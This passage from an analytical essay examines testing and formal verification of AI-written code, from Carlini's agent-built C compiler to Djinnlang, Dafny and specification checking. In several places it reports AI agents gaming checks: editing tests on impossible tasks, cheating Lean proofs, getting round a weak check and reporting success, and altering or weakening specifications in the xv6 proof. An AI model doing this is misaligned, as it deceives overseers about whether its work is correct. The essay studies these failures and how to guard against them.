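Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Carlini thinks the tests have to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that a change had to pass before it was added to the shared code.

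The Linux kernel was harder to test because it is one huge program that either runs or doesn't. All 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the script could narrow down the search by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Different agents could then work on different files.

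The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture" suite. But it needed GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of producing a program were still buggy. It couldn't build every project, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed.

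Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, read the compiler's source code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a milestone because the AI kept a large system coherent instead of writing isolated pieces. He compares it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He thinks several design choices suggest that the agents were trying to pass tests, where a human would have built something more general. He concludes that the compiler won't work well far beyond its test suite, and says its list of reported bugs seems to confirm this.

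Zhao and colleagues later ran the new compiler on their own C compiler tests. It passed 97.8% of the simple tests and 83.3% of the 299 harder ones. On valid programs that combined several features, it passed over 97%. The agents had worked with the torture suite during development, and 150 of the harder tests came from it, so these scores are weaker evidence against Lattner's less favorable verdict than they seem. Nearly all the failures came from programs that a C compiler should reject. For example, the new compiler accepted a call that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, and a variable for fractional numbers whose initial value was the word "hello".

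The torture suite checks that correct programs give correct results, but not that the compiler rejects incorrect ones. The agents therefore had little reason to build in the error messages that Dijkstra thought valuable. Accepting a malformed program isn't a mistranslation in Leroy's sense, because such a program has no meaning to preserve. A programmer who passes three numbers by mistake still gets no warning. Better models may well have fixed the slow output by now, since Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't compile any large real project and its successor could. But a stronger model will meet a requirement missing from the tests only if it also works from the C standard.

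Few projects are as easy to test as a C compiler. C has a written standard, decades of test suites, and a trusted compiler, GCC, that gives the right answer for almost any input. The shopkeeper has no checkout already known to be right to compare the new one against. Even with these advantages, Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never verified themselves, and warned that "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

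### A fix that emptied the output

The tests in people's heads can be much weaker than the ones in a test suite. Trail of Bits makes Vendetect, a tool that compares two codebases and reports which parts of one were copied from the other. A developer who suspected code theft ran Vendetect and, when it crashed, asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function that calls itself repeatedly, which in Python can exhaust the available memory. It wrote a detailed bug report and submitted a long proposed change that replaced the function.

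Vendetect's creator reviewed the change and at first found the explanation plausible. The crash was gone, but Vendetect now reported nothing and failed its existing tests. The original function had been safe, because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The developer's files included two whose names differed only in a capital letter. A Mac normally treats such names as the same, so the version-control program Git had reported an error, which Vendetect passed on in a confusing way. The correct fix was to make the error message clearer.

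If the only test is whether the program still crashes, a program that does nothing passes. An empty report from a plagiarism detector is dangerous because it looks the same as a report on two collections with nothing in common. The developer could easily have concluded that nobody had copied the code.

Proper tests caught the mistake here. They failed as soon as the reviewer ran them, and an agent that ran them would have seen the same failures. They worked because people had written them earlier to check what Vendetect was for, and Claude's theory about the crash had no influence on them. But they didn't reveal the real cause. The person who had written the function had to spend several minutes debugging to find it.

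### Tests written by the builder

Supporters of the analogy can reply that AI also makes tests easy to write. An agent can write hundreds of tests for a checkout where a person would write ten. It can also write fuzzers, which test programs with random inputs, like the one Lebar's models wrote for NVIDIA's compiler. A fuzzer can find bugs without anyone specifying what a particular user wants, because a crash is nearly always wrong, and so is a difference between two programs that should behave alike.

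Agents can also write property checks, which run a program on many random inputs to check that a general rule always holds. One rule for a shop might be that adding goods to an order never makes it cheaper. The shopkeeper's discount breaks this rule, because an order of £100 costs £100 but an order of £105 costs £94.50. The checkout is doing exactly what the shopkeeper asked, and the check has found a consequence that the shopkeeper may never have noticed. Tests that take little effort to write are valuable for finding such consequences. But only the shopkeeper can decide whether the consequence is acceptable, and an agent trying to make every check pass might change the discount or drop the check without telling the shopkeeper.

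Tests written by the builder are least likely to catch the builder's own misreadings. If an agent reads "over £100" as including £100, it may write `total >= 100` and then a test that an order of £100 costs £90. That test would pass, and so would a million random tests whose expected prices came from the same agent. By the rule of three, those passes would show that the program almost always matches the agent's reading of the request, but they would give no evidence that the reading is right.

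Richter and Papadakis found with their altered exercises that shared misreadings are common enough to worry about. If a model wrote both a program and its tests from the same text, the tests would presumably often contain the program's mistake.

One remedy is to give the builder and the tester separate information. Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks with altered tests. One agent read the task description and the existing code, then wrote a small program to calculate the right answers. They hid the tests from this agent because it might have copied the error they wanted to find. A second agent translated the tests into the same notation as the program, and a third compared the result with the program.

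With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, this method wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% when five runs of the same model saw everything and voted. The separated agents wrongly cleared fewer tasks because they gave no verdict on 35% of them, while the vote always gave one. They found slightly fewer of the contradictions, 57% against 60% for the vote. For someone trying to stay in control, no verdict is still much better than a false all-clear, because it shows where a person needs to look.

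Separation helps less when the request leaves out the behaviour being tested. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour missing from the description, and the method reached no verdict on 57% of those. The shop's vouchers are a gap of this kind. Suppose one agent builds the checkout and another writes the tests. If one uses £84 as the total for a customer with a voucher and the other uses £95, a test fails and exposes the missing rule. If both use £95, every test passes and the shopkeeper doesn't find out that the rule was missing.

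## Writing a formal specification and having the AI prove that it was met

A proof covers every permitted input, so it rules out errors that a test suite could miss. *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler* (2025) concludes that an AI model counts as a compiler only when its code comes with a proof that the code meets its specification. A footnote leaves open whether the specification should be in mathematics or in ordinary language, but a machine can check a proof only against a formal statement. For example, it can check that the customer pays 0.9*t* for every order total *t* over £100, but not that good customers get a fair discount, unless "good" and "fair" are formally defined.

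### Checking the result instead of the translator

CompCert's users trust it because a proof about the compiler itself covers every program it translates. Nobody has a comparable proof about a language model. Leroy describes two methods that don't require such a proof.

In translation validation, the compiler needs no proof. After each run, a second program called a validator compares the source program S with the compiled code C, and answers "true" only if it can establish that C preserves the meaning of S. The proof is about the validator:

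for every S and C: if Validate(S, C) = true, then C preserves the semantics of S

Leroy combines an unproved compiler, Comp, with this validator to make a new compiler, Comp′:

1. Run Comp on S. If it reports an error, report an error.
2. If it produces code C, run Validate(S, C).
3. If the answer is "true", output C. Otherwise, report an error.

Comp′ is a verified compiler because it outputs code only in step 3, and the proof about the validator guarantees that this code is faithful. This holds whatever Comp does, even if it is full of bugs or gives a different answer each time. The method is attractive when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler, because then there is less to prove. Framatome's separate checker for its reactor diagrams is also a validator.

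No program can decide in every case whether two programs mean the same thing, so a validator must sometimes reject correct code. The user then gets an error message, which is annoying but safe. Accepting incorrect code is much worse. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from systems in which language models rewrite code for speed. One automatic validator, Alive2, accepted only 38.2% of the test programs from such a system. Another system combined a limited automatic check with a language model as judge, and its false-acceptance rate of 33.8% makes it unsuitable as the validator in Leroy's construction.

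Leroy's other method is proof-carrying code. The producer supplies the code and a proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient runs a checker on the proof. The method needs no source program, so it suits an AI builder that starts from a specification. Checking a proof is routine even when finding it takes great ingenuity, so the recipient has to trust only the checker.

Either method changes the earlier calculation about repeated attempts, because a sound proof checker never accepts a program that violates the formal specification. A builder that succeeds only once in a hundred tries will need a hundred tries on average, but none of its failed attempts will be accepted. Letting an agent revise its work until the check passes also does no harm, whereas it can do harm when the check is a set of tests.

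When a translation is from one formal language to another, a program can write the statement that needs proving. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a tool generated a definition of correctness for the translation of each of 1,276 statements from a logic textbook. Without human help, AI models then produced translations with proofs for 97% of the statements. Theorem Labs estimates that the verification alone would have taken people two and a half years of work. The shop's checkout has no formal source to generate a definition of correctness from, so somebody has to write it.

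### A language with no executable code

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, built a programming language in which the programmer writes only specifications. An AI model writes the code and the proofs, and a verifier called Dafny accepts or rejects them. Their introductory example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its specification has these parts:

- `func max(list: seq<int>) -> r: int` names the function, which takes a list of whole numbers and returns one whole number, `r`.
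- `requires |list| >= 1` limits it to lists with at least one number.
- `r in list` requires the result to be one of the numbers in the list.
- `for x in list: x <= r` requires every number in the list to be no larger than the result.

Each line of the specification states a fact, and the order of the lines doesn't matter. Nothing in it runs, including the last part, which looks like a loop. The specification doesn't give the builder a method for finding the largest number.

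Write pre(*x*) for the condition on the input and *q*(*x*, *o*) for the statement that output *o* satisfies all the lines for input *x*. The AI must write a program *f* that always finishes, and prove three things:

1. Uniqueness: for every *x*, *o*₁ and *o*₂, if pre(*x*), *q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *q*(*x*, *o*₂), then *o*₁ = *o*₂.
2. Existence: for every *x*, if pre(*x*), then there is some *o* such that *q*(*x*, *o*).
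3. Correctness: for every *x*, if pre(*x*), then *q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

To prove uniqueness for `max`, suppose *o*₁ and *o*₂ both satisfy the specification for the same list. Since *o*₁ is in the list and nothing in the list is larger than *o*₂, *o*₁ ≤ *o*₂. By the same reasoning *o*₂ ≤ *o*₁, so the two are equal. Both constraints are necessary for the proof. For the list [3, 5], 5 and 7 would both be acceptable answers if the programmer forgot `r in list`, and 3 and 5 would both be acceptable if the programmer forgot the last line. Without the condition on the input, the existence proof would fail, because an empty list has no largest number.

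Proving that a program is correct also proves that some output satisfies the specification, because the program's own output does. A separate attempt to prove that such an output exists is still useful, because it will fail if the specification contradicts itself, whatever program the builder writes.

Henniger and colleagues add uniqueness to ordinary formal verification. Most formal specifications state a few important properties and leave the rest to whoever writes the code. In Djinnlang, only one result can satisfy *q* for each permitted input, so if *f* and *g* are both correct programs for the same function, *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are equal for every permitted *x*. The builder therefore has no choice about what the function returns, and regenerating the code can't change an answer unless somebody has changed the specification.

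This rule would catch some of the shopkeeper's mistakes. Suppose the specification gives a price of 0.9*t* if the total is over £100, but gives no price for other totals. In Djinnlang, an "if" without an "else" leaves the output unconstrained in the other case, so an order of £80 could cost anything, and the uniqueness proof fails. Or suppose one line takes the voucher off before the discount and another takes it off afterwards. A customer with £110 of goods and a £15 voucher would have to pay £95 under the first line and £84 under the second. No price satisfies both, so the existence proof fails. Djinnlang therefore provides the error messages that Dijkstra found lacking in English, for both gaps and contradictions.

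Henniger and colleagues also recommend stating the same thing twice. Their specification for printing a whole number computes each digit with `% 10`, the remainder after division by ten, and separately requires each character to be between "0" and "9". If the programmer types `% 100` by mistake, the two requirements conflict and verification fails.

### The loop with the verifier

A conventional program, the translator, first writes two files. One contains the specification in Dafny's notation. The other contains the outline of the program and the statements to prove, all with empty bodies. An ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, then fills in the bodies and runs a verification command.

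That command first translates the specification again, in case the agent has altered the first file. It then searches the agent's file for instructions that would make Dafny accept a claim without proof, such as `assume`, and confirms that every statement is still there word for word. After these checks, Dafny checks the proofs, with a two-minute limit for each. If one fails, the agent reads the errors and tries again. When all the proofs pass, Dafny's compiler turns the code into a program.

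Agents given impossible coding tasks often edited the tests. Here an edited statement no longer matches the translator's output, so the check fails before Dafny starts. But an agent can still cheat in ways that the checks don't catch. In Lean, another language for programs and proofs, an agent can give a function one definition for the proofs and a different one for the machine to run. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a set of verification tasks, guards against this and several other tricks. The graders rejected GPT-5.5's attempts as cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to prove at its highest reasoning setting. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that agents wrote and proved, describes an agent that got round a weak check and reported success.

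### Two builders, one specification

Henniger and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra specifications for a Sudoku solver, a data compressor, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Together, the specifications required 256 proofs or pieces of code, and both models completed all of them. Each model then had one round to make its programs faster, and still had to provide the same proofs.

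| | Sudoku solver | Data compressor | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 70 | 81 | 166 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5.1 | 448 | 545 | 1,440 |
| Lines of code, GPT-6 Astra | 197 | 210 | 359 |
| Lines of proof, Fable 5.1 | 1,274 | 2,585 | 2,564 |
| Lines of proof, GPT-6 Astra | 468 | 356 | 514 |
| Test job | Hard puzzles | 4 MB of text | A billion steps |
| Time, Fable 5.1 | 0.13 s | 0.63 s | 18.5 s |
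| Time, GPT-6 Astra | 47.8 s | 25.6 s | 189 s |

At list prices, Fable's work cost $1,026 and took about 21 hours, while Astra's cost about $47 and took 33 minutes. Most of the $1,026 was spent on making the compressor faster, but Fable's first acceptable version still took more than six hours and cost $236, which is a lot for compiling 81 lines.

The two Sudoku solvers give the same answer to every puzzle, but Fable's solved the hard ones about 370 times faster. The gap was even larger before the round of optimisation, when Astra's first solver hadn't finished the hard puzzles after 15 minutes. Astra's first compressor crashed immediately on all the large files because it ran out of memory for nested function calls. The proofs were still sound, because Dafny's logic doesn't include a real computer's limit on how deeply function calls can nest.

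Other experiments show the same gap. *AxDafny* (2026) took competition problems of medium difficulty and produced verified programs for 52 of them. Only 6 passed the competition's tests, while 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 the memory limit. The researchers had converted the programs to Python, a slow language, which probably accounts for some of the failures. Agents also have a reason to prefer slow programs, because simple algorithms are easier to reason about. Ye, Lou and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. In those cases the agents proved all 250 specifications for their own code but only 201 for the original.

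A slow but simple program can be a good specification for a faster one. Ye, Ghai and colleagues have an agent take an existing program *f* and write a faster one, *f*′, with a proof that *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every input *x*. This is translation validation with AI as the translator, and nobody has to write a separate specification. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, they got faster versions of 156 out of 189 small functions, each with a proof that it was equivalent to the original.

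One function looks for the item that makes up more than half of a list. The original counts every item and then searches the counts. The agent's version stops as soon as any count passes half, which made it 3.7 times faster. Stopping early is safe only because two different items can't both make up more than half of the same list, and the agent also proved this. Another rewrite stored earlier results instead of recomputing them, and ran more than 4,000 times faster on the test inputs.

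The gains were smaller in whole applications. Ye, Ghai and colleagues had agents translate 17 real programs into Lean and then optimise them, which made typical jobs about 12% faster. The optimised programs were still roughly seven times slower than the originals in C, C++, Go and Rust. The proofs cover only the step from the unoptimised Lean version to the optimised one. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like the original program comes from tests.

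### Whether a precise specification is just another program

Programmers usually reply that writing a specification precise enough to rule out unwanted programs is itself programming, so the AI saves little work. A vaguer specification leaves the builder free to produce something its writer doesn't want. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) makes this argument and lists the idea that specifications are simpler than the code among the misconceptions of AI enthusiasts. Parnas and Thoughtworks made much the same point.

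*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification stands for the set of all programs that satisfy it. Making the specification more precise shrinks that set, but not necessarily to one program. The Djinnlang results confirm this. Djinnlang requires a specification to determine a function's output as completely as possible, yet Fable and Astra still wrote very different solvers.

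In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala accepts that specifications and programs lie on a spectrum and that one language may sometimes serve for both. He points out that two features usually distinguish a specification. It describes the result but not how to get there, and it often allows several results, which gives the implementer some freedom. A database query has both features. A query for all orders over £100 defines which orders belong in the answer. The database decides whether to read through every order or use an index, a sorted list of totals that lets it skip the small ones. The resulting plan may be complicated, but programmers save only the query and let the database work out a new plan when it needs one.

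The example also shows that the separation fails when the database's own plan is too slow. Chlipala admits that expert users then spend a great deal of time adjusting queries and adding indexes. To do this they have to study the plan, much as early FORTRAN programmers studied machine code. Chlipala proposes putting the required speed into the specification. SQL doesn't normally allow this, but Djinnlang's creators plan to add it to their language.

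Chlipala expects specifications to be much shorter than code when the code contains a lot of clever optimisation, and the line counts support this. Fable's fast Sudoku solver has more than six times as many lines as the specification. Astra's first solver, which was slow, had 76 lines of code against 70 of specification, and Astra's first compressor was shorter than its specification, at 72 lines to 81. The Sudoku specification is short because the rules are simple and the only difficulty is finding a solution quickly.

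Djinnlang's own translator is a less favorable example. Henniger and colleagues wrote it in Djinnlang, with a specification of 4,088 lines. The AI's implementation has 4,715 lines, only 15% more, plus 31,823 lines of proof. The specification is long partly because they repeated themselves on purpose and had to spell out the error messages. But much ordinary software resembles the translator more than the Sudoku solver. A shop's checkout contains many separate decisions about discounts, vouchers, delivery, tax and refunds, and few difficult algorithms. A specification that has to include every decision will probably be about as long as the code.

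A specification as long as the program can still be easier to check. Its lines hold in any order, so a reader can understand a line without following the program's steps. The verifier also detects contradictions between lines. While drafting the translator's specification, Henniger and colleagues found that four of the statements were impossible to prove because the draft was wrong, whereas ordinary code would have run with those mistakes in it.

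So the sceptics are right that people still have to make the decisions that matter, but that doesn't make writing a formal specification pointless. Their objection even comes close to supporting the compiler analogy. Compilers keep programmers in control because source code has an exact meaning, and a formal specification can serve as the same kind of source when AI builds the system. But the analogy then holds only for people who can write or at least read formal specifications, which is a narrower conclusion than most of its advocates want. It doesn't cover the shopkeeper, who can do neither and still has to state intent in English.

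In a narrow domain, a formal specification may be readable enough for users to check. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal language that reads almost like English, for setting up computers with a tool called Ansible. The user confirms a statement in that language, and a verifier checks the AI's code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The approach depends on a small vocabulary of terms with fixed meanings, such as files, users and packages. One could imagine a similar language for shops, but someone would first have to define terms such as "voucher".

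### Letting a competitor write the program

Anyone who doesn't specify everything needs a way to tell which gaps are harmless. Chlipala suggests that a company imagine letting its biggest competitor write any program that meets the specification, then ask whether it would be happy to use the result.

Suppose the shop's specification requires only that an order over £100 costs 0.9*t* and any other order costs *t*. The competitor could write a checkout that meets this specification but takes five minutes to calculate the price, shows each customer the previous customer's address, or sends the competitor a copy of every order. To rule these out, the shopkeeper would have to add requirements on speed, privacy, and what the checkout may send to whom. According to Chlipala, people especially often get security, privacy, maintenance and ease of use wrong in specifications.

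The competitor could also store old orders in a form that the next version can't read. Chlipala proposes specifying that the next version starts from the existing database. The shop then has to keep a record of the database's format, even though an AI chose it.

Some languages prevent some kinds of malicious behavior by design. A Djinnlang function can't send or store data, so the competitor could do no worse than make `max` slow. When a program prints or reads files, its specification lists those steps in order. But Djinnlang can't yet express a general rule such as a ban on network traffic after the program has read a password.

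Chlipala's test and Djinnlang's uniqueness rule lead to different specifications. If the shopkeeper doesn't mind how a customer list is ordered, a list in any order would pass Chlipala's test. Djinnlang would reject a function that returned such a list until somebody specified the order. The Sudoku specification has the same problem because some grids have several solutions. Henniger and colleagues had to ask for the solution that comes first when the digits are read as a sequence, which no puzzle solver cares about.

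A machine can check uniqueness. The competitor test depends on the shopkeeper's imagination, and a shopkeeper who has never thought about privacy won't picture the competitor violating it. But uniqueness covers only the outputs, and it forces people to settle trivial questions such as the exact wording of error messages. Henniger and colleagues want to relax it for cases like that. The two work best together, with uniqueness for what the program returns and the competitor test for everything else.

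### What still has to be trusted

A proof leaves some things to trust, and for a Djinnlang program the trusted base includes:

- the specification, together with any Dafny definitions that it uses;
- the translator, and the fixed code that carries out a program's steps in order;
- the connections to the outside world, such as the code that reads files;
- Dafny and the tools it rests on, including Z3, which does much of the automatic reasoning;
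- the software and hardware that run the finished program.

The AI model and the code and proofs it wrote are not on the list. That is a large achievement, because they are the parts that nobody has read.

An AI wrote and proved the translator using Djinnlang itself. Henniger and colleagues first had a model write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. The new translator then reproduced its own proof statements exactly and verified itself. The proof still depends on the 4,088-line specification describing the right translation, so anyone who doubts the translator has to read it.

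Faults in the trusted base do occur. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. No one had proved that code correct. Rinard's tests of the Axon compiler also found mistakes in the assumed model of the processor.

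Such faults resemble compiler bugs, because all Lean users share one runtime and a single repair fixes the fault for everyone. Assumptions about a program's surroundings are harder to share. Chlipala thinks the most important remaining risk may lie in the description of the other systems a program deals with. The shop's proof might assume that the payment company reports each payment once. If the company sometimes reports one twice, the checkout may send the goods twice and still meet its specification. Chlipala therefore recommends concentrating tests on the boundary with other systems.

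The specification doesn't cover some properties, such as speed and memory use. Timing can still leak a secret key, as it can with a conventional compiler. Djinnlang also can't yet handle programs in which several activities share data at the same time, which excludes most large online services.

The builder may also fail to find a proof. The programmer then learns only that time has run out, which could mean that the specification is contradictory, that the proof is hard or that the model is too weak. This didn't happen with any of the four Djinnlang programs. Preventing this failure requires a capable model, because a checker only prevents wrong answers.

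### How much AI can prove

Models have quickly become capable at formal verification. DafnyBench tests whether a model can add the hints that Dafny needs to verify an existing program. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best result was about 68% in the original study and about 89% for the best single model in a later one. In June 2026, *AxDafny* reported 92.7%.

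VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems in the language Rust, appeared in May 2026. Given the specification and the code, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved that the code met the specification on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems. When it had to write the specification, the code and the proof from an English description, it succeeded on 5.29%. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems needed for the whole set. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

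The two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had a single attempt, while Opus 5.5 worked as an agent that could submit each proof up to 40 times, and it wrote its proofs in Lean instead of the benchmark's own system. Still, 71% of Opus 5.5's proofs passed the first official check. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, proved all ten theorems in a sample at its medium setting for about 50 cents each, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none. Opus 5.5 was given both the specification and the code, so its perfect score applies only to the proof stage.

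Larger projects are harder because one change can invalidate proofs elsewhere. *Vero* contains 43 projects, each with several modules, and requires agents to write both the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5 met 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. The missing proofs mostly depended on facts about the whole project that the agent hadn't discovered. Successful agents built a library of intermediate results and reused them. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the best models, and the speed of progress on VeriContest suggests that 27 is already out of date.

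People have also used AI to verify substantial systems. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents that built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote none of the code. A presentation by Lean (2026) quotes a Microsoft engineer who said of the company's cryptographic library, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The presentation also reports a 39,000-line proof about Move, a language for financial contracts. Claude handled the repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed a person.

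The largest example is an operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. People had written its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and agents wrote most of the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long. The work took 102 days, compared with about three person-years for CompCert's much shorter proof. The researchers didn't read the proofs, but they designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

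The main theorem describes what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This requires the kernel to share memory between programs correctly, handle interruptions and restart properly after a power cut. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved the theorem for the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. Whenever they changed the source and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. The proofs exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including one that crashed the system if a file had too many links.

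The theorem limits what the system may print, but doesn't require it to print anything. A computer that never responded would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it did respond. They also haven't proved that one program can't learn another's secrets.

Their experience with the agents shows why the statements to be proved need protection. Early on, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier. Putting them in separate files largely solved this. More seriously, the agents had proved a theorem about recovery after a power cut that assumed the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't show that anyone's files would survive. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. The proof was valid and the checker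 had accepted it, so they learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

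## Checking that the specification says what was meant

The agents' theorem about xv6 and power cuts had a valid proof, but it wasn't the theorem that Kaashoek and Zeldovich wanted. The proof checker couldn't have detected the mismatch because it compares the program only with the formal statement, not with what they meant.

Councilman and colleagues put this in terms of sets. *U* is the set of programs the user would accept, and ⟦*s*⟧ is the set of programs that satisfy a specification *s*. The user wants a program in *U*, but a verifier can only show that a program is in ⟦*s*⟧. If every program in ⟦*s*⟧ is also in *U*, then proving that a program satisfies *s* also proves that the user would accept it. No machine can check whether this condition holds, because only the user knows what is in *U*. Lahiri also holds that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

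Suppose the shop's specification gives a price of 0.9*t* for every total *t* of £100 or more, and *t* otherwise. It gives exactly one price for every order, so it would pass Djinnlang's checks for gaps and contradictions. But it is still wrong if the shopkeeper wanted an order of exactly £100 to cost £100. The shopkeeper could say so at once if asked about that order. Most methods of checking specifications therefore look for the right question to ask, or for mistakes obvious enough to find without asking.

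### When the AI writes the specification too

People often get specifications wrong themselves. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) draws on thousands of students' attempts to use Alloy, a specification language that some universities teach. For each of 15 requirements, all about a sentence long, the students wrote an average of 137 wrong specifications that differed in meaning from one another. For the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues", they wrote 312.

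A student who writes a wrong specification at least knows what it was supposed to mean and may notice the mistake later. If an AI writes both the specification and the program, the same misreading can end up in both, and a proof would then show only that the program matches the specification.

An AI that sees a faulty program may also write a specification to match it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with its requirement in English. They asked for a formal specification for each program without saying whether the program was correct. A specification that captured the requirement should have made verification fail, but the researchers could class each model's specifications as faithful for only about a quarter of the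 programs.

In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed verification. The specification was too weak in 74 of these and repeated the program's mistake in the other 111. The models worked without extended reasoning, and the automatic classification couldn't place many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications, so the figure of a quarter may be too low. The 111 cases are more worrying, because a user would have received a wrong program with a proof that it was right. Writing the specification before the program exists would remove this danger, but not the danger of misreading the request.

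Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *AuXSpec* how a misreading can survive several checks. They had models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each specification had two versions, one that described a right answer and one that a computer could run on test cases, along with a proof that the two agreed. All of the specifications had also passed tests and review by other models. One of the researchers then compared 300 of them with the original problems. This comparison and the attempts at proof together exposed 14 errors. In nine, both versions contained the same mistake, so the proof that they agreed had still succeeded.

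### Two specifications that say too little

Suppose the requirement is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification is:

for every *i*: result[*i*] ≤ result[*i* + 1]

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring items, so none are in the wrong order. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same items as the input.

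It is easy to write a specification that leaves out part of what was meant. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs instead of relying on a few examples. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that each item in the output is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. The two ordinary tests it was meant to improve on, one of which expects [1, 2, 3] from [1, 3, 2], would have caught that function.

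Even the repair can go wrong. One might require every item in the input to appear in the result, and every item in the result to appear in the input. For [3, 1, 3], the result [1, 3] meets that requirement. If the numbers are order totals, the shop has lost an order. Requiring the same length as well still allows [1, 1, 3]. The condition has to count:

for every value *v*: *v* occurs as many times in the result as in the input

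With both conditions in place, [1, 3, 3] is the only possible result.

Experts missed a similar mistake in a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny. The task was to find the elements that two arrays, `a` and `b`, have in common. One line of the specification ruled out repeats in the result. The other was:

`ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

The arrow `==>` means "implies", so this line requires every number in the result to be in both arrays. GPT-4 also wrote a program that met the specification, and the researchers who reviewed the specification by hand labelled it "strong". But the specification doesn't require the result to contain *all* the common elements, so an empty list satisfies both lines.

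Changing one symbol repairs the specification:

`ensures forall x :: x in result <==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

The double arrow means "exactly when". A number must now be in the result if it is in both arrays, and only then.

### Measuring what a specification allows

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes a method that exposed this mistake. The method tests a specification before anyone has written a program. Let φ(*x*, *y*) mean that the specification accepts output *y* for input *x*, and let *T* be a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*.

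The specification is *sound* for *T* if it accepts every right output:

φ(*i*, *o*) is true for every (*i*, *o*) in *T*

To measure *completeness*, replace each right output with several wrong ones and count how many the specification rejects:

completeness = (wrong outputs rejected) / (wrong outputs tried)

The arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] have the common elements [4, 5]. The table shows the results of checking this correct output and five wrong ones against three specifications: one that accepts anything, GPT-4's, and the repaired version.

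| Output | Accepts anything | GPT-4's (`==>`) | Repaired (`<==>`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] (right) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| [4] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| [5] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| [6] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [4, 5, 7] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [4, 5, 5] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Completeness | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

All three are sound, so soundness alone doesn't distinguish a useful specification from an empty one. Lahiri's tool also gave GPT-4's specification a score of 0.6, because the specification accepted the wrong outputs [4] and [5]. The tool generates wrong outputs by making small random changes to correct ones, such as dropping an element. It uses the Dafny verifier to check each one, because specifications with phrases such as "for every *x*" often can't run as ordinary code.

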